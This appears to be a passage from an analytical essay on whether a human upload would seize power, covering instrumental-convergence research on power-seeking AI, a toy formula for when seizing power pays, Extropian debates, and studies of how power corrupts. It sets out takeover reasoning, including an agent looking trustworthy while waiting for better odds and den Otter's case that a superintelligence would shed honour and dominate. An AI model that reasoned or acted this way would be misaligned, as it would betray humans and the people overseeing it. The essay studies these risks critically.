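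Hume's examples suggest that kindness can fail too. He thought Europeans had imagined themselves in this position because of their superiority over the people they called Indians, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". He also wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery. Men, when united, were always strong enough to do this, but he thought women could often break up the alliance by charm and persuasion. The weaker side therefore needs some hold over the stronger, but it need not be force. An upload that still wanted friends or admirers among biological humans would give them such a hold.

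Hume describes a being that could survive and reproduce entirely alone. He says it would put itself before every other being whenever it could. An upload that repaired its own machines and made its own copies would be nearly as self-sufficient. But Hume also assumes that his solitary being loves only itself, which does not follow from its self-sufficiency.

Hume's theory explains why people adopt rules of justice better than it explains what they do once they no longer need them. A woman who uploads at fifty has spent decades respecting other people's property, and the habit may last after it stops being useful to her. She may also reject Hume's view. Many people believe they owe justice to infants and to severely disabled adults, who can neither bargain nor retaliate. Someone who sincerely believes this has a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on how strong others are.

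### Instrumental reasons to seek power

Glaucon assumed that everyone wants more than a fair share. A more recent argument for expecting domination starts instead from the fact that power is useful for almost any purpose. A mind that cared only about proving theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off.

Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this argument for AI systems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls a goal "convergent" if reaching it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final aims, across a wide range of aims and situations. The usual examples are staying alive, keeping one's aims from being changed, gathering resources and information, becoming more intelligent and keeping options open. Most of these are ways of having power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI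 an Existential Risk?*, bases his case for concern about AI on this kind of incentive. He adds that creating any agents much more intelligent than people calls for caution, and that similar caution would apply to new biological agents, including human ones.

Alexander Turner and colleagues put the argument into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always follows the plan that earns it the most. Suppose one door leads to a single final state, such as shutdown, and another leads to a room from which the agent can reach any one of three other states. If the four rewards are random, the best one is behind the second door three times out of four. Someone who doesn't know the agent's aims should therefore expect it to choose the door that keeps more options open.

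*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the earlier results to agents that choose imperfectly. The tendency to seek power appears in a wide range of decision procedures whose target someone could change, including any that depends on the expected utility of outcomes.

Tarsney objects that theorems of this kind assume that the agent adds up rewards over time and discounts later ones, and that they also assume a good deal about its surroundings. His own version uses decision trees and allows any ranking of the final outcomes. He concludes that power is in some sense a convergent goal, but that this often gives little help in predicting what an agent will do. A seat in parliament and a large fortune each make possible some things that the other does not, so nobody can say which gives more power without knowing what the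 agent wants. According to Tarsney, Gallow (2024) accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think that seeking power is one of them.

Tarsney finds the argument more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. People worry that uploads could be such agents, so the criticisms of the general theory are less reassuring here than they would be for an office worker choosing between two jobs.

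### Whether the argument applies to a person

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that supporters of instrumental convergence treat several different claims as one. Power might help many agents achieve their aims even if those agents don't pursue it. They might also pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Agents have more than one aim, and they won't always sacrifice the rest for the one that power would serve. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He adds that most people find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing.

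His subject is AI, but the point is stronger for an upload, because an upload would start with a human's mix of aims. The example of the two doors assumed that we knew nothing about what the agent wanted, and we would always know something about what a human candidate wants. Suppose she wants to watch her children grow up, finish writing a history of the Baltic and stay close to friends who tell her when she is wrong. Ruling the world would help her finish the history, but it would probably ruin the friendships, because few people speak freely to someone who could destroy them. So absolute power would not let her have everything she could want. If she cares how she gets things, it would also rule out any life in which she had never betrayed anyone.

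Modest aims are also easier to satisfy. Someone who wants a house, a garden and time to paint gains little from owning far more land. But Hobbes argued that people who would be content "within modest bounds" may have to expand anyway, because others will attack them if they don't. An upload might have more to protect than we do, because she could hope to live much longer. If she hoped to live for 1,000 years and faced a 0.1% risk of destruction each year, she would have only a 37% chance of surviving that long. Even a small threat from biological humans would then be worth removing, though she might remove most of it by storing backups in distant places and leaving the humans alone.

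Idealists' aims are the hardest to satisfy, because a person who wants to end disease, poverty and war everywhere can always use more power. Crocker's second reason for distrusting himself was also impersonal, since he thought he might find a better use for humanity's atoms. A responsible organisation might therefore not make people safer by choosing an altruist to upload first, because an altruist may have a stronger instrumental reason to take control than a contented egoist. Yudkowsky expected the organisation to choose someone who also respected other people's goals, and that respect might protect people better than the altruism would.

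### The choice in numbers

A simple calculation shows how external and inner restraint combine. Suppose an upload is deciding whether to seize power. Let *C* be the value to her of continuing to cooperate, *S* the value of a successful seizure and *F* the value of a failed one. Let *m* be the moral cost, meaning how much she would mind having made the attempt, whether or not it worked. If the chance of success is *p*, then on average the attempt is worth

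*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *m*.

This is greater than *C* when

*p* > (*C* + *m* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

All the values are on her own scale, and only their relative sizes matter. The table sets *S* at 100 and varies the rest.

| Her situation | *C* | *F* | *m* | Chance of success she would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains a lot from cooperation, no conscience | 90 | 0 | 0 | More than 90% |
| The same, with a weak conscience | 90 | 0 | 5 | More than 95% |
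| The same, with a strong conscience | 90 | 0 | 15 | Impossible (105%) |
| Gains less from cooperation, strong conscience | 40 | 0 | 15 | More than 55% |
| The same, with backups that soften failure | 40 | 20 | 15 | More than 44% |
| Gains a lot from cooperation, but thinks it her duty to rule | 90 | 0 | −20 | More than 70% |

In the third row, she would not try even if success were certain, because victory would be worth 100 − 15 = 85, less than the 90 she already has. In general, she will never try if *m* is greater than *S* − *C*, which is how much more she values ruling than cooperating. That condition doesn't depend on the value of failure, so although backups might make her bolder if she were already open to trying, they could not tempt her if *m* were above that threshold.

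The difference between a high threshold for seizing power and an unreachable one matters more over time. An upload with no conscience that would act only with a 90% chance of success would cooperate today if its chance were 60%. If its lead kept growing, it could wait until its chance passed 90%, and it would look trustworthy until then. External restraint delays such an upload and may give others time to catch up. A strong enough moral objection would stop an upload for as long as neither its conscience nor how much it valued power changed.

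In the third row, her conscience doesn't have to be very strong to stop her, because she has so little to gain. The same conscience is too weak in the fourth row, where the only change is that she gets less from other people. Her moral cost would have to exceed 60 to rule out an attempt. A person could therefore be safe among equals and become dangerous after outgrowing them, without any change in her values.

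In the last row, *m* is negative because she would feel guilty about *not* seizing power. Someone who believed that only she could prevent a disaster might feel this way. Her conscience would then push her to seize power, and a stronger conscience would make her more likely to try.

However, the formula weighs conscience against the benefits of domination, and some people never make that comparison. If a man thinks that enslaving others is out of the question, changing *C* or *S* would make no difference to him. The formula also uses her own estimate of *p*. An upload that overestimated its chances could start a war that it would lose, and biological humans might suffer almost as much as if it had won.

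### More and den Otter on the value of other minds

In the summer of 1999, four months after the exchange about whom to upload first, members of the Extropian list argued over what other people would be worth to a superintelligence. In the formula's terms, they disagreed about *C*.

Den Otter thought almost nothing would stop an upload from dominating others. Humans would be as slow and predictable to a superintelligence as ants are to us, and it would have no rational reason to help them become its competitors. Den Otter argued that altruism, bonding and honour evolved because our ancestors were weak and had to cooperate, and that a nearly omnipotent being would discard these "vestigial handicaps" and try to control everything.

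Max More (1999), the president of the Extropy Institute, replied that by the same reasoning adults should keep children ignorant, since educated children will grow up to compete with them. He thought den Otter was treating life as a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what another loses. More said that if Africa became as rich as Europe and America, it would add enormously to the world's ideas, goods and services. He argued that a superintelligence that helped humans to upload would likewise gain more people to trade with. More added that he would not want total control even for himself. He allowed that den Otter's conclusion might follow for an omnipotent being, but he considered omnipotence "a fantasy to be reserved for religions".

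Den Otter answered on 1 August that a being could do without others long before it was omnipotent, and concluded that cooperation was for the weak and limited. If it ran into a problem, it could build more computing modules or experiment with new ways of thinking. It would be practically immortal, so it could take as long as it liked. If it felt lonely, it could remove its desire for company or create another mind. The value of peers would then fall to zero and later become negative, because peers use up resources and might have goals that included destroying it.

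Yudkowsky agreed that such a being would not need peers or feel lonely, though he was unsure whether it would be in a hurry. Phil Osborn (1999) disagreed entirely. He thought an isolated conscious mind gradually goes insane without feedback from the world and can see itself properly only through a relationship with another conscious mind. Den Otter's solitary superintelligence could create a companion, but this would not obviously solve Osborn's problem, because an obedient companion might not provide the relationship he had in mind, and an independent one would be the kind of peer den Otter wanted to avoid.

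Standard economics partly supports More's argument. Trade can benefit both parties even when one of them is better at everything, because the stronger party saves time for the work it does best. Suppose an upload can write a contract in a minute and a human lawyer needs eight hours. Hiring the lawyer would save the upload a minute, minus the time it spent explaining the job and checking the result. But to an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, the eight-hour wait would feel like eleven months. The land and electricity that supported the lawyer might instead support a copy of the upload that did far more work. Trade would still bring some gain in theory, but the gain could easily be too small to protect anyone.

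That objection is weaker against trade with other uploads, which is what More proposed. Other uploads could keep up with the superintelligence, and they might know or invent things it would not have thought of. But they could also threaten it, as den Otter said. More's argument therefore gives a superintelligence a reason to raise humans to its own level only if it would still feel safe afterwards. His argument offers less to people who want to stay biological.

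Den Otter's account of what the being would discard is harder to defend. He expected it to drop honour because honour evolved for weak creatures, but to keep the desires for survival and pleasure, which also evolved. When Yudkowsky asked why selfishness was any less arbitrary than honour, den Otter replied that selfishness keeps its owner alive, whereas honour can lead people to suffer or die for others. That is a good reason for a vulnerable creature to be wary of honour, but a being that nobody can hurt would lose little by keeping a promise to the weak. The power that made cooperation unnecessary would therefore also remove den Otter's main objection to honour.

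He also assumed that a mind would want to remove any desire that had stopped being useful. People do not usually think of their love for their children that way. If a woman wants her friends to flourish for their own sake, removing that desire would make her less likely to do what she now wants. The instrumental reasons for seeking power are also reasons to keep one's final aims. They would be reasons to drop friendliness only for someone who had valued it as a means all along, as Crocker said he valued his own altruism.

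Den Otter proposed a way to keep some external restraint. Several people, or several thousand, could upload together and improve at the same rate, so that none got ahead. He thought they would be more likely to compromise than to fight, though he admitted that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself". Yudkowsky had put the chance of keeping millions of minds in step at zero. Even if the plan worked, it would recreate Hobbes's rough equality only among the uploads. Biological humans would still be in the position of Hume's creatures, unless some uploads took their side.

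### Why history cannot settle it

Nobody has ever been able to take over the whole world. Communications were too slow, armies were too small, there were too many rivals, and every ruler had to sleep and eventually die. The fact that nobody has done it is therefore not evidence of whether people would accept or refuse such power if they could have it.

Smaller differences in power provide some evidence. In Hume's example of European conquest, a large local advantage went together with great cruelty. But most conquerors set out to conquer, and most rulers worked hard to become rulers, so their conduct is better evidence about ambitious people than about someone who happened to upload first, such as a retired schoolteacher.

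Ordinary people's restraint is hard to interpret. Most people stop pursuing wealth or office at some point, partly because they have enough, but also because getting more would take years of effort and might ruin them. A decisive advantage would remove most of that effort and risk, so someone who would never spend decades plotting to become a dictator might still accept the position if it were easy to get.

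Very few people with such power would want everyone else dead, if only because rulers enjoy being praised. A human takeover is therefore less likely to end in extinction than in oppression, though this is a guess about how people would behave in conditions nobody has experienced.

The risk also depends on how many people get the chance. Suppose 5% of people would seize power if they could do it safely. If one person chosen at random had the opportunity, the risk would be 5%. If 20 people chosen at random had it one after another, the chance that at least one would take it would be about 64%. Nobody knows the true percentage, and the first people to upload would not be a random sample.

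## Whether power changes the person who holds it

If the first upload were a retired schoolteacher, people would know that she had not schemed for the position, but they would still have reason to ask how it might change her. If power corrupts, as the proverb says, her good record as a teacher would be weak evidence of how she would rule.

The proverb comes from a letter to Bishop Creighton in which the English historian Lord Acton wrote that power "tends to corrupt" and that absolute power "corrupts absolutely". Econlib (2013) highlights his much less famous next sentence: "Great men are almost always bad men." That could be true even if power changed no one, since bad people might be better at reaching the top.

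### What the proverb could mean

Power might change people's character, so that someone who used to be fair becomes unfair. It might instead reveal what they were like already, because they can now do things they always wanted to do. Or unscrupulous people might try harder to get it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), offer a simple model that helps to separate these claims. A leader who starts with *L* can take an amount *x*, which earns him *l* for each unit he takes. Other people think it acceptable to take up to *n*. Beyond that, each further unit costs him *k* in guilt or discomfort, so his overall satisfaction is

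*L* + *lx* − *k* × max(*x* − *n*, 0).

A person will take more than they should whenever *l* is greater than *k*. If power changes people, *k* falls as they gain power, which is what Bendahan and colleagues expected. If power only reveals character, *k* was low all along and the person had lacked the opportunity to take more. If power attracts bad people, those who seek it are the ones with a low *k*.

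The difference matters to anyone choosing whom to upload. If power lowers *k*, they can't learn much about how candidates will behave afterwards by testing them beforehand. If *k* stays the same, a good enough test could find people with a high *k*, and the choosers would learn more by giving a candidate power in small steps than by interviewing them. If the problem is who applies, they could choose someone who hadn't applied.

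Acton may have been too harsh about great men. Dorf (2016) reports in *Avoiding the Perils of Power* the psychologist Dacher Keltner's claim that in many settings megalomaniacs and sociopaths are less likely than decent people to gain power, because people prefer to give it to someone who will use it for the common good. But this preference protects people only when they choose who gets power. An upload could also gain it by stealing computing time, or by being rich enough to pay for the first scan.

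### Leaders in a money game

Researchers who study real officeholders cannot easily tell whether holding office changed them or whether selfish people were more likely to seek office. Bendahan and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning power at random. They recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university, made 162 of them leaders, and let each leader decide once, anonymously, how to divide real money between themselves and followers sitting in the same room.

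By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to add 20 to the follower's share, or take 50 more and reduce the follower's share by 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 more and reduced the follower's share by 180. Others had three followers, who split the same total loss. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader would enrich himself at the group's expense.

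| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The selfish choices were clearly more common among leaders with more power, but that doesn't show that their characters had changed. A student might feel equally bad about cheating whether he takes 50 points or 150, but cheat only for at least 100. He would behave well with three options and badly with four, with the same conscience in both cases. The extra followers raise a similar problem, which Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. When three people share a loss of 60, each loses only 20, so the leader may feel that he is hardly hurting anyone.

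Their second experiment was closer to the case of someone who declares good intentions and then gains power. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader ought to do. About 81% named the default, 16% the generous option and 3% the selfish one. Bendahan and colleagues told everyone these results. They then had 168 leaders, who earned about $59 on average, play 15 rounds in three stages. All the leaders started with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 of them received two more followers, and in the third they also received the very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

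Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with low power never used it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would act selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% and then 39%. For low-power leaders, who had played for just as long, it stayed around 14%, so practice alone doesn't explain the rise.

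But more than half of the leaders with *low* power also broke the standard they had set. Most of these students would take some of another student's money if they safely could, and extra power made this weakness worse. Their standard was an opinion about leaders in general, not a promise, but the gap between their words and their conduct should still worry anyone relying on what a candidate says before uploading.

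Bendahan and colleagues also measured the students' honesty with a personality questionnaire several weeks before the experiment. The more honest students made fewer selfish choices at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. This counts against the idea that power only reveals character, at least if the questionnaire measured the relevant part of character.

Power had a stronger effect on leaders whose saliva contained more testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) later found that power increased the exploitative, entitled side of narcissism in people with high baseline testosterone. Neither result shows that testosterone causes the difference, because the researchers measured the hormone and did not administer it. If it does, an upload's makers would partly determine its character by choosing how to simulate its hormones.

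There is some evidence that power affects how people think about right and wrong. *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) describes an experiment that varied how many followers and options leaders had. Leaders with more followers used less principled moral reasoning, and leaders with more options were freer to act in their own interest. The difference in reasoning is harder to explain as a response to having more to gain.

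### Power and moral identity

Other psychologists think power gives people more freedom to be themselves. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, concludes that the effects of power are not predictably negative and may depend on the individual. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which power led to more selfish behaviour among people who saw relationships as exchanges of benefits than among people who felt responsible for others' needs.

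In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues tested a similar idea with "moral identity", meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. They surveyed working adults about their jobs and ran a laboratory experiment. Their work used a commons dilemma, in which people draw on a shared resource and everyone loses if they take too much. Feeling powerful went with more self-interested behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one.

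This is the sort of person Lorrey hoped to find in 1999, someone whose sense of self depended on their integrity. If DeCelles and colleagues are right, power could make such a person more trustworthy. Bendahan and colleagues' findings on honest students offer less hope, although habitual honesty differs from caring about being moral. DeCelles and colleagues also studied people's sense of their own power, while the leaders in the Swiss study actually controlled other people's money. Neither result deserves much weight until someone has tested moral identity and real power together, with far more at stake.

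### The approach theory and its tests

Much of this research draws on a theory from Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003). *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* defines power as the capacity to change other people's condition by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them, and distinguishes it from status, the respect that others grant. According to the theory, powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel better, think more automatically and act with less inhibition, while people without power attend to threats, think more carefully and hold themselves back.

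The theory predicts that power makes people bolder, so they become more likely to act on an impulse, whether it is to hit a subordinate or to help a stranger. It also suggests that a decent person could do harm without any change in what she wants, because she might stop checking whether her plans would hurt anybody.

Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined results from 813 samples with 269,534 participants and found good support for the theory. Power was more closely linked to the bold responses than to a loss of caution, and it influenced behaviour largely through people's emotions.

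*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025), a second large analysis, combined 245 samples and separated the power people had from the power they felt they had. Holding power made people feel powerful, which made them bolder, but it also directly made them more inhibited. This may be because real office brings responsibility and scrutiny along with control, though that is only a guess. If it is correct, an upload that had escaped everyone's scrutiny would still feel powerful but would lose what usually tempers that feeling.

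Studies of misconduct and of kindness have produced different results. Zhang and Wei (2023) analysed 132 samples and found more unethical behaviour among people with power, but less among people with status. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) covers 48 papers with 14,871 participants. It reports that temporarily making people feel powerful had no reliable effect overall on helping, giving and cooperating.

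The effect depended on whether anyone was watching. When other people could see the behaviour, participants who felt powerful were about three-quarters of a standard deviation more generous than those who felt less powerful. When nobody could see, they were about a third of a standard deviation less generous, although that figure alone could be due to chance. The difference between the two conditions is hard to explain by chance, but it rests on only 23 comparisons. It is consistent with Glaucon's argument in Plato's Republic that people would stop acting justly if nobody could see them. Powerful people may behave well partly because they like to be admired. If so, the wish for admiration would restrain a dominant upload only while it cared what biological humans thought.

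### Failed replications

Some well-known results in this field have not held up. In one experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked participants to recall a time when they had power over someone, or someone had power over them, and then to draw an E on their own foreheads. Those who recalled having power more often drew it so that it looked correct to themselves but backwards to others. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view.

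FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, and it failed. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports attempts in person and with online participants in the United States and Britain. Only the American online group showed a difference in the predicted direction, and the combined result was compatible with no effect.

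The weak point in experiments on power may be how they try to make people feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports that common techniques for doing this failed in two preregistered studies. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues defended the technique of asking people to remember having power. In their four experiments, its effects shrank or reversed when people found the memory hard to recall. That could explain some of the failures, but an effect that depends on how easily people recall a memory is a poor guide to what years of actually holding power would do.

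Bendahan and colleagues had criticised the memory technique for similar reasons, and their results don't depend on it. Those results are better evidence than the forehead experiment, though they too come from a single university. Having little power can also tempt people to behave badly. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power tell more lies to make themselves look good.

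### From a few dollars to unlimited power

Nobody can estimate from these experiments how likely an upload would be to oppress people. The 78% figure describes students, with an average age of about 21, who were deciding whether to take a few dollars from classmates. Someone who would take a classmate's money might still refuse to take his home, but a much larger prize might also tempt people who can resist a few dollars.

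In one respect, the experiments resemble an upload's situation more closely than most real governments do, because the leaders knew that their anonymous followers could not punish them. Real rulers have to worry about rivals, colleagues and successors. The experiments show that a fair number of ordinary people cheat when those restraints are missing and the harm is small.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about the effects of holding power for a long time. Even in the longer one, leaders played only 15 rounds before returning to their ordinary lives as students. A fast enough upload could experience centuries of holding power in one calendar year, so even a very slow change in its character could be complete before biological humans noticed it had begun.

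### Rulers who could have kept power

Some rulers have had much more power than the Swiss students, and for much longer. The Roman general Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC and became dictator with no fixed term. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate. By 79 BC he had given up his offices and retired to the country, where he died a year later.

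Sulla is a hard case for the claim that absolute power corrupts absolutely, because he gave it up when nobody could have made him. But he had used it with great cruelty first. Someone who promised to hand power back, and kept that promise, could still abuse it in the meantime. Sulla also faced some external restraint. He had depended on his soldiers and on the nobles he restored to office, and he could retire safely because thousands of his veterans owed him their farms.

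George Washington is the usual example of a man who resisted the temptation of power. In March 1783, some of his unpaid officers were considering defying Congress, and he talked them out of it. That December he returned his commission to Congress and went home to Virginia. But he would have had a poor chance of making himself king, because most of the army had already gone home, there was no money to pay the rest, and the states had their own militias. His restraint therefore shows good character more clearly than it shows what he would have done with a decisive advantage.

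General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq took power in Pakistan in July 1977, overthrowing the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He promised elections within 90 days, then postponed them. His government hanged Bhutto in 1979, and Zia stayed in power until he died in a plane crash in 1988. Perhaps he never meant to keep the promise, or perhaps he came to enjoy ruling. He also had a more practical reason to postpone the elections. Bhutto was still popular and might well have won, and Pakistan's constitution treated the overthrow of the government as high treason, so Zia could have been executed if he had handed back power.

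Zia needed his army's loyalty and later wanted American aid, but neither made him keep his word. The external restraint he feared most gave him a reason to break it. An upload with a decisive advantage would not have this fear while it ruled, but it might if it were about to give up that advantage. People who want an upload to hand power back would therefore do well to make sure it can do so safely.

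### An evolutionary explanation

In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested why sincere people might abuse power. Among our ancestors, a man who used power to take more wives and give his children more meat would have left more descendants. But nobody would make him chief if he announced that plan, and people don't lie well enough to hide it reliably. Evolution might therefore have favoured men who honestly believed that the existing leaders were corrupt and that the tribe needed new ones. Once in charge, such a man would enjoy power and think it fair that he had more than others, even though he had never planned to abuse his position.

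On this account, a candidate's sincerity is weak evidence of how he will behave. The young revolutionary would pass a lie detector test, because he isn't lying. In a sequel, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky concluded that people should distrust their own feeling that everyone would be better off with them in charge. He recommended a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so seems good for the tribe. The same concern applies to the upload who thinks it her duty to rule, who may be most dangerous when she feels most certain that she is right.

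The argument is speculative, and nobody has tested it directly. Yudkowsky granted that hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any man from rising far above the others, so our ancestors may seldom have had much power to abuse. The argument also doesn't fit the worst modern rulers very well. Stalin used his power mostly to get more of it and to destroy supposed enemies, and used comparatively little of it for luxury or for his children. A simpler explanation is that people who get away with small abuses learn that they can get away with larger ones.

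Yudkowsky also thought that people could overcome the tendency. He once realised that he could publish a one-sided account of a reporter who had treated him badly without being challenged. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure, but he recognised the tendency in himself and fought the feeling down within a few minutes. Ten years later he was willing to name people he would trust with far greater power.

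A faithful upload would inherit any such tendency, whether evolved or learned, because an emulation works by reproducing the causes of a person's behaviour. If a crude scan failed to capture what makes power enjoyable, that would not be reassuring, because the scan might also have missed the person's sense that cruelty is wrong.

### Removing the drive for status

People who can run a human mind in software might also be able to change it. Some writers on AI safety have suggested that a virtual human could be made without envy or the drive for status, which should make it somewhat safer. If power corrupts through these feelings, removing them would address the cause, which no biological ruler has been able to do.

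However, engineers might be able to run a mind without being able to edit it. They could copy a brain accurately without knowing which of its connections produce envy, much as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. Eckersley and Sandberg thought it might be safer to make uploads before neuroscience was far advanced, but those early uploads would also be the hardest to edit reliably.

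Adult social feelings may also be too closely connected to remove one at a time. Someone who wants to be admired has a reason to be generous when people are watching, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest this is true of many powerful people. Editing out the wish for admiration might also remove the sense of shame. Zhang and Wei found less misconduct among people with status, so a ruler who no longer cared about being respected might be worse than one who cared a great deal. The edit also would not address Crocker's second reason for distrusting himself, which was that he might rationally, and without envy, find a better use for humanity's atoms.

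An edit would also weaken the evidence for trusting her. If the schoolteacher behaved honestly for forty years, she did so while caring what her neighbours thought, and nobody would have seen how she behaves without that feeling. The people who edited her would have great influence over a future ruler, and they would still have all the drives they had removed from her.

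## Whether the person's values would survive uploading and self-modification

Even if nobody edits the schoolteacher and power doesn't change her character, she might still come to want different things. Value drift is gradual change in what a mind cares about, whether or not it would have approved of the change beforehand. Everyone's values drift to some extent. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list the usual causes in humans. People's values can change with their physical condition, such as when they are starving, and change in predictable ways with age. People also adopt new values under social pressure, or because they learn something or hear a new argument.

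Uploading would affect all of these. An upload need not starve or grow old, but engineers would have to decide whether and how its simulated brain should age. Its social circle would change. If it ran fast, it would also encounter more information and arguments than any human has.

### Errors in the scan or the model

A copy could have the wrong values from the start and still seem accurate. Some people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain, become callous or start shoplifting while their memory is still good. If an uploaded schoolteacher had a similar fault, she might remember every pupil's name and feel nothing for them. Testers who checked only her memory and intelligence would miss the fault.

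A fault in how the model learns would be harder to catch, because it would appear only with time. If engineers could not measure how a person's connections change over weeks and months, they might train a program to approximate those changes. The upload could then behave like the original person for half a minute or a day, but slowly become someone else, because it would be learning from experience in a way that no human brain does. A test would have to last as long as the fault took to appear. If the upload ran at 1,000 times human speed, testers could observe twenty subjective years in about a week.

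### Life without a body or familiar company

Hormones, hunger, tiredness and touch all affect how people treat one another. A simulated body could give an uploaded person some of these influences, if engineers knew which ones to include. People paralysed from the neck down do not generally stop caring about others, which suggests that losing bodily influences might matter less than it seems. But they still have hormones and a heartbeat, so they are weak evidence about a mind that has neither.

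Friends and neighbours also help to keep a person's values steady by objecting when she goes wrong. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would wait what felt like nearly three hours for a friend who took ten seconds to answer a question. She could live among other uploads running at her speed, but if they were copies of her, they would share her blind spots and might all drift the same way without noticing. Being cut off from other people could also protect her, because social pressure sometimes makes decent people join in cruelty.

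### Situations that human morals never met

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks human values may fail for the same reason that machine learning systems do. A program trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs can give absurd answers when given pictures unlike those it was trained on. Dai suspects that people, too, behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations. He worries that AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, and that their values would then produce essentially random answers. An upload with great power would be in the same position, even if the power didn't come from AI.

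He gives the example of someone who finds that a game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May she shut it down? Does it matter if she saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy? Always leaving it running isn't a safe answer, because the game uses resources that might do more good elsewhere. An upload would face much the same questions about copies of herself.

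This problem can arise even if the schoolteacher's values have not drifted since the day of the scan. Those values might not determine an answer to such questions, in which case preserving them perfectly would not help.

Dai's remedy is more and better moral reflection. A commenter, cousin_it, disagreed, arguing that reflection is dangerous and that instinct keeps it in check. A person might conclude from a grand theory that killing a whole class of people would bring a golden age, yet feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and can't guide people outside it, though he also thought that instinct and reasoning should check each other.

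For an upload tempted to dominate people, cousin_it's argument is stronger. Whether it is all right to kill or enslave your neighbours is one of the oldest moral questions, and our instincts about it are clear. But instinct responds most strongly to victims we can see. An upload could ruin millions of people by redirecting their electricity and might feel very little while doing it.

Uploading could also make it easier to avoid unfamiliar situations. Dai suggested that emulated people might live together in a safe and familiar virtual environment, where nobody could manipulate them, and that an AI might take its final goals from these people. An upload that ran the world directly could not be sheltered in this way.

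### Deliberate enhancement

Den Otter feared that the kindest candidate might turn into a mass murderer, but he did not describe in his answer to Lorrey how enhancement would cause this.

Greater intelligence alone might not change an uploaded person's values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes it, holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. If that is right, becoming more intelligent need not make a person crueller or kinder. But nobody could raise an upload's intelligence without changing the rest of her mind. Finnveden and colleagues think that humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of many habits of thought and intuitions, so there may be no separate part of the brain containing her values that an engineer could leave unchanged. For example, an edit that improved her concentration might work partly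 by making other people's distress easier to ignore.

If people picked the kindest of 10,000 applicants for enhancement, almost any random change in her kindness would be for the worse, because she would have little room to improve. This would be true even if enhancement were as likely to make a cruel person kind as to make a kind person cruel.

A series of small edits could do more harm than a single large one. Suppose an upload removes her boredom so that she can finish long projects. She then spends thirty years on one and loses touch with her friends. Her grief over losing them distracts her from the work, so she removes that too. She approved of each edit when she made it, but she would have refused the first one if she had foreseen where it would lead.

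### Competition that rewards risky edits

Competition might lead uploads to accept edits that none of them would otherwise choose. Suppose each new edit makes an upload 10% more productive but has a 1% chance of damaging her conscience without anyone noticing. After 20 edits, she is 6.7 times as productive, with an 18% chance that her conscience has been damaged. A rival who refuses every edit avoids this risk but may no longer be able to afford the hardware she runs on.

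Customers would notice the extra output from an edit much more easily than the damage to the upload's values. Some damage might be profitable, because an upload that no longer minded cheating people could undercut honest ones. Uploads could agree to ban risky edits, but each would be tempted to break the ban, so they would need some way to inspect one another.

The pressure to self-modify would be strongest in a market like Hanson's, where no upload dominates the rest. An upload with a decisive advantage would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could leave its mind alone. Competition would therefore protect people from a single ruler, but it would also make the individual uploads more dangerous.

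### A thousand years in one calendar year

Even rare changes become likely over a long enough life. Suppose the chance of a harmful change in values is 0.1% in each subjective year, and that what happens in one year has no effect on the risk in any other. The probability that a mind keeps its values for *n* years is then

0.999^*n*.

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. If its values had a 0.1% chance of changing in each subjective year, it would have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of ending the calendar year with them intact. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

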